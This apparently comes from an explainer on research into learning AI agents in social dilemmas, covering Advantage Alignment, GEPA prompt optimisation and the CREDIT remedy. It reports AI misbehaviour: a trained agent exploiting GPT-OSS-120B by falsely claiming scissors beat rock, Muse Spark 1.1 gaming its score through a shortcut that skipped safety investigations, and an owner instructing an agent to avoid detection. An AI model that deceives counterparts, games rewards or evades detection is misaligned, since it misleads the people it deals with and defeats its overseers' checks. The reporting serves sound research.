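| | Against a greedy agent | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy agent** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Agent trained to maximise the joint total** | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 41.6 |

A greedy agent gets 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent. Its owner could expect 41.6 by adopting Advantage Alignment too, so greed is no longer the better choice. As with a boycott, one owner changes the other's incentives by changing its own agent's learning. But this method doesn't need a majority, and an owner who adopts it alone loses only 1.3 per round against a greedy opponent.

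An Advantage Alignment agent can influence an opponent that is still learning. When the researchers trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. Against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, the new agent learned to exploit its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

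The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs with Qwen produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, failed. During training, the method also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a rival owner would keep private. An owner could avoid this requirement by training against copies of its own agent, as the researchers did, but real rivals might behave differently.

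A reward can also produce the right result for the wrong reason. Malenfant used GEPA, in which a model studies scored records of its own play and rewrites its instructions to score higher. The model's weights stay fixed, so an owner who rents a model could also use this method. The score rewarded success and penalised each investigation of a partner's case. With Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's rate of investigation fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

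The new instructions were a shortcut, to choose the option with the second-highest visible value, which worked because the highest-valued option was always unsafe in these games. When Malenfant made the danger independent of the visible values, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% under its original instructions. When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, the rate fell to zero, compared with 100% under the original instructions.

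Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains agents on sets of games that look identical but have the danger hidden in different places, so no shortcut works in all of them. An investigation earns credit only if it improves the result in every version by more than it costs. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 learned this way to investigate, warn and use the warnings, and kept doing so when the danger moved. Three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-7B and Gemma 4B, also learned to investigate but often failed to use the warnings. This suggests that a planner should check what an agent does to earn a payment, because a payment for healthy trees might reward something other than restraint.

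### When the owner pays

The money in all these experiments was simulated, so no owner lost anything. In practice, fining the owner could work even if the model did not respond to the fine, because the owner could change the instructions the same day or install a check that stops the picker at three apples. The owner would do so only if they noticed the fines, found out which conduct caused them and lost more from the fines than they gained from the violations. An owner might also instruct the agent to avoid detection.

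Owners often cannot retrain the model themselves. An organisation that rents a language model pays the fine, but the developer controls the weights and has a reason to act only if customers complain or leave, or if their contracts pass the cost on to it. Until then, one owner may restrain its own picker with better instructions while the same model keeps overpicking in other orchards.
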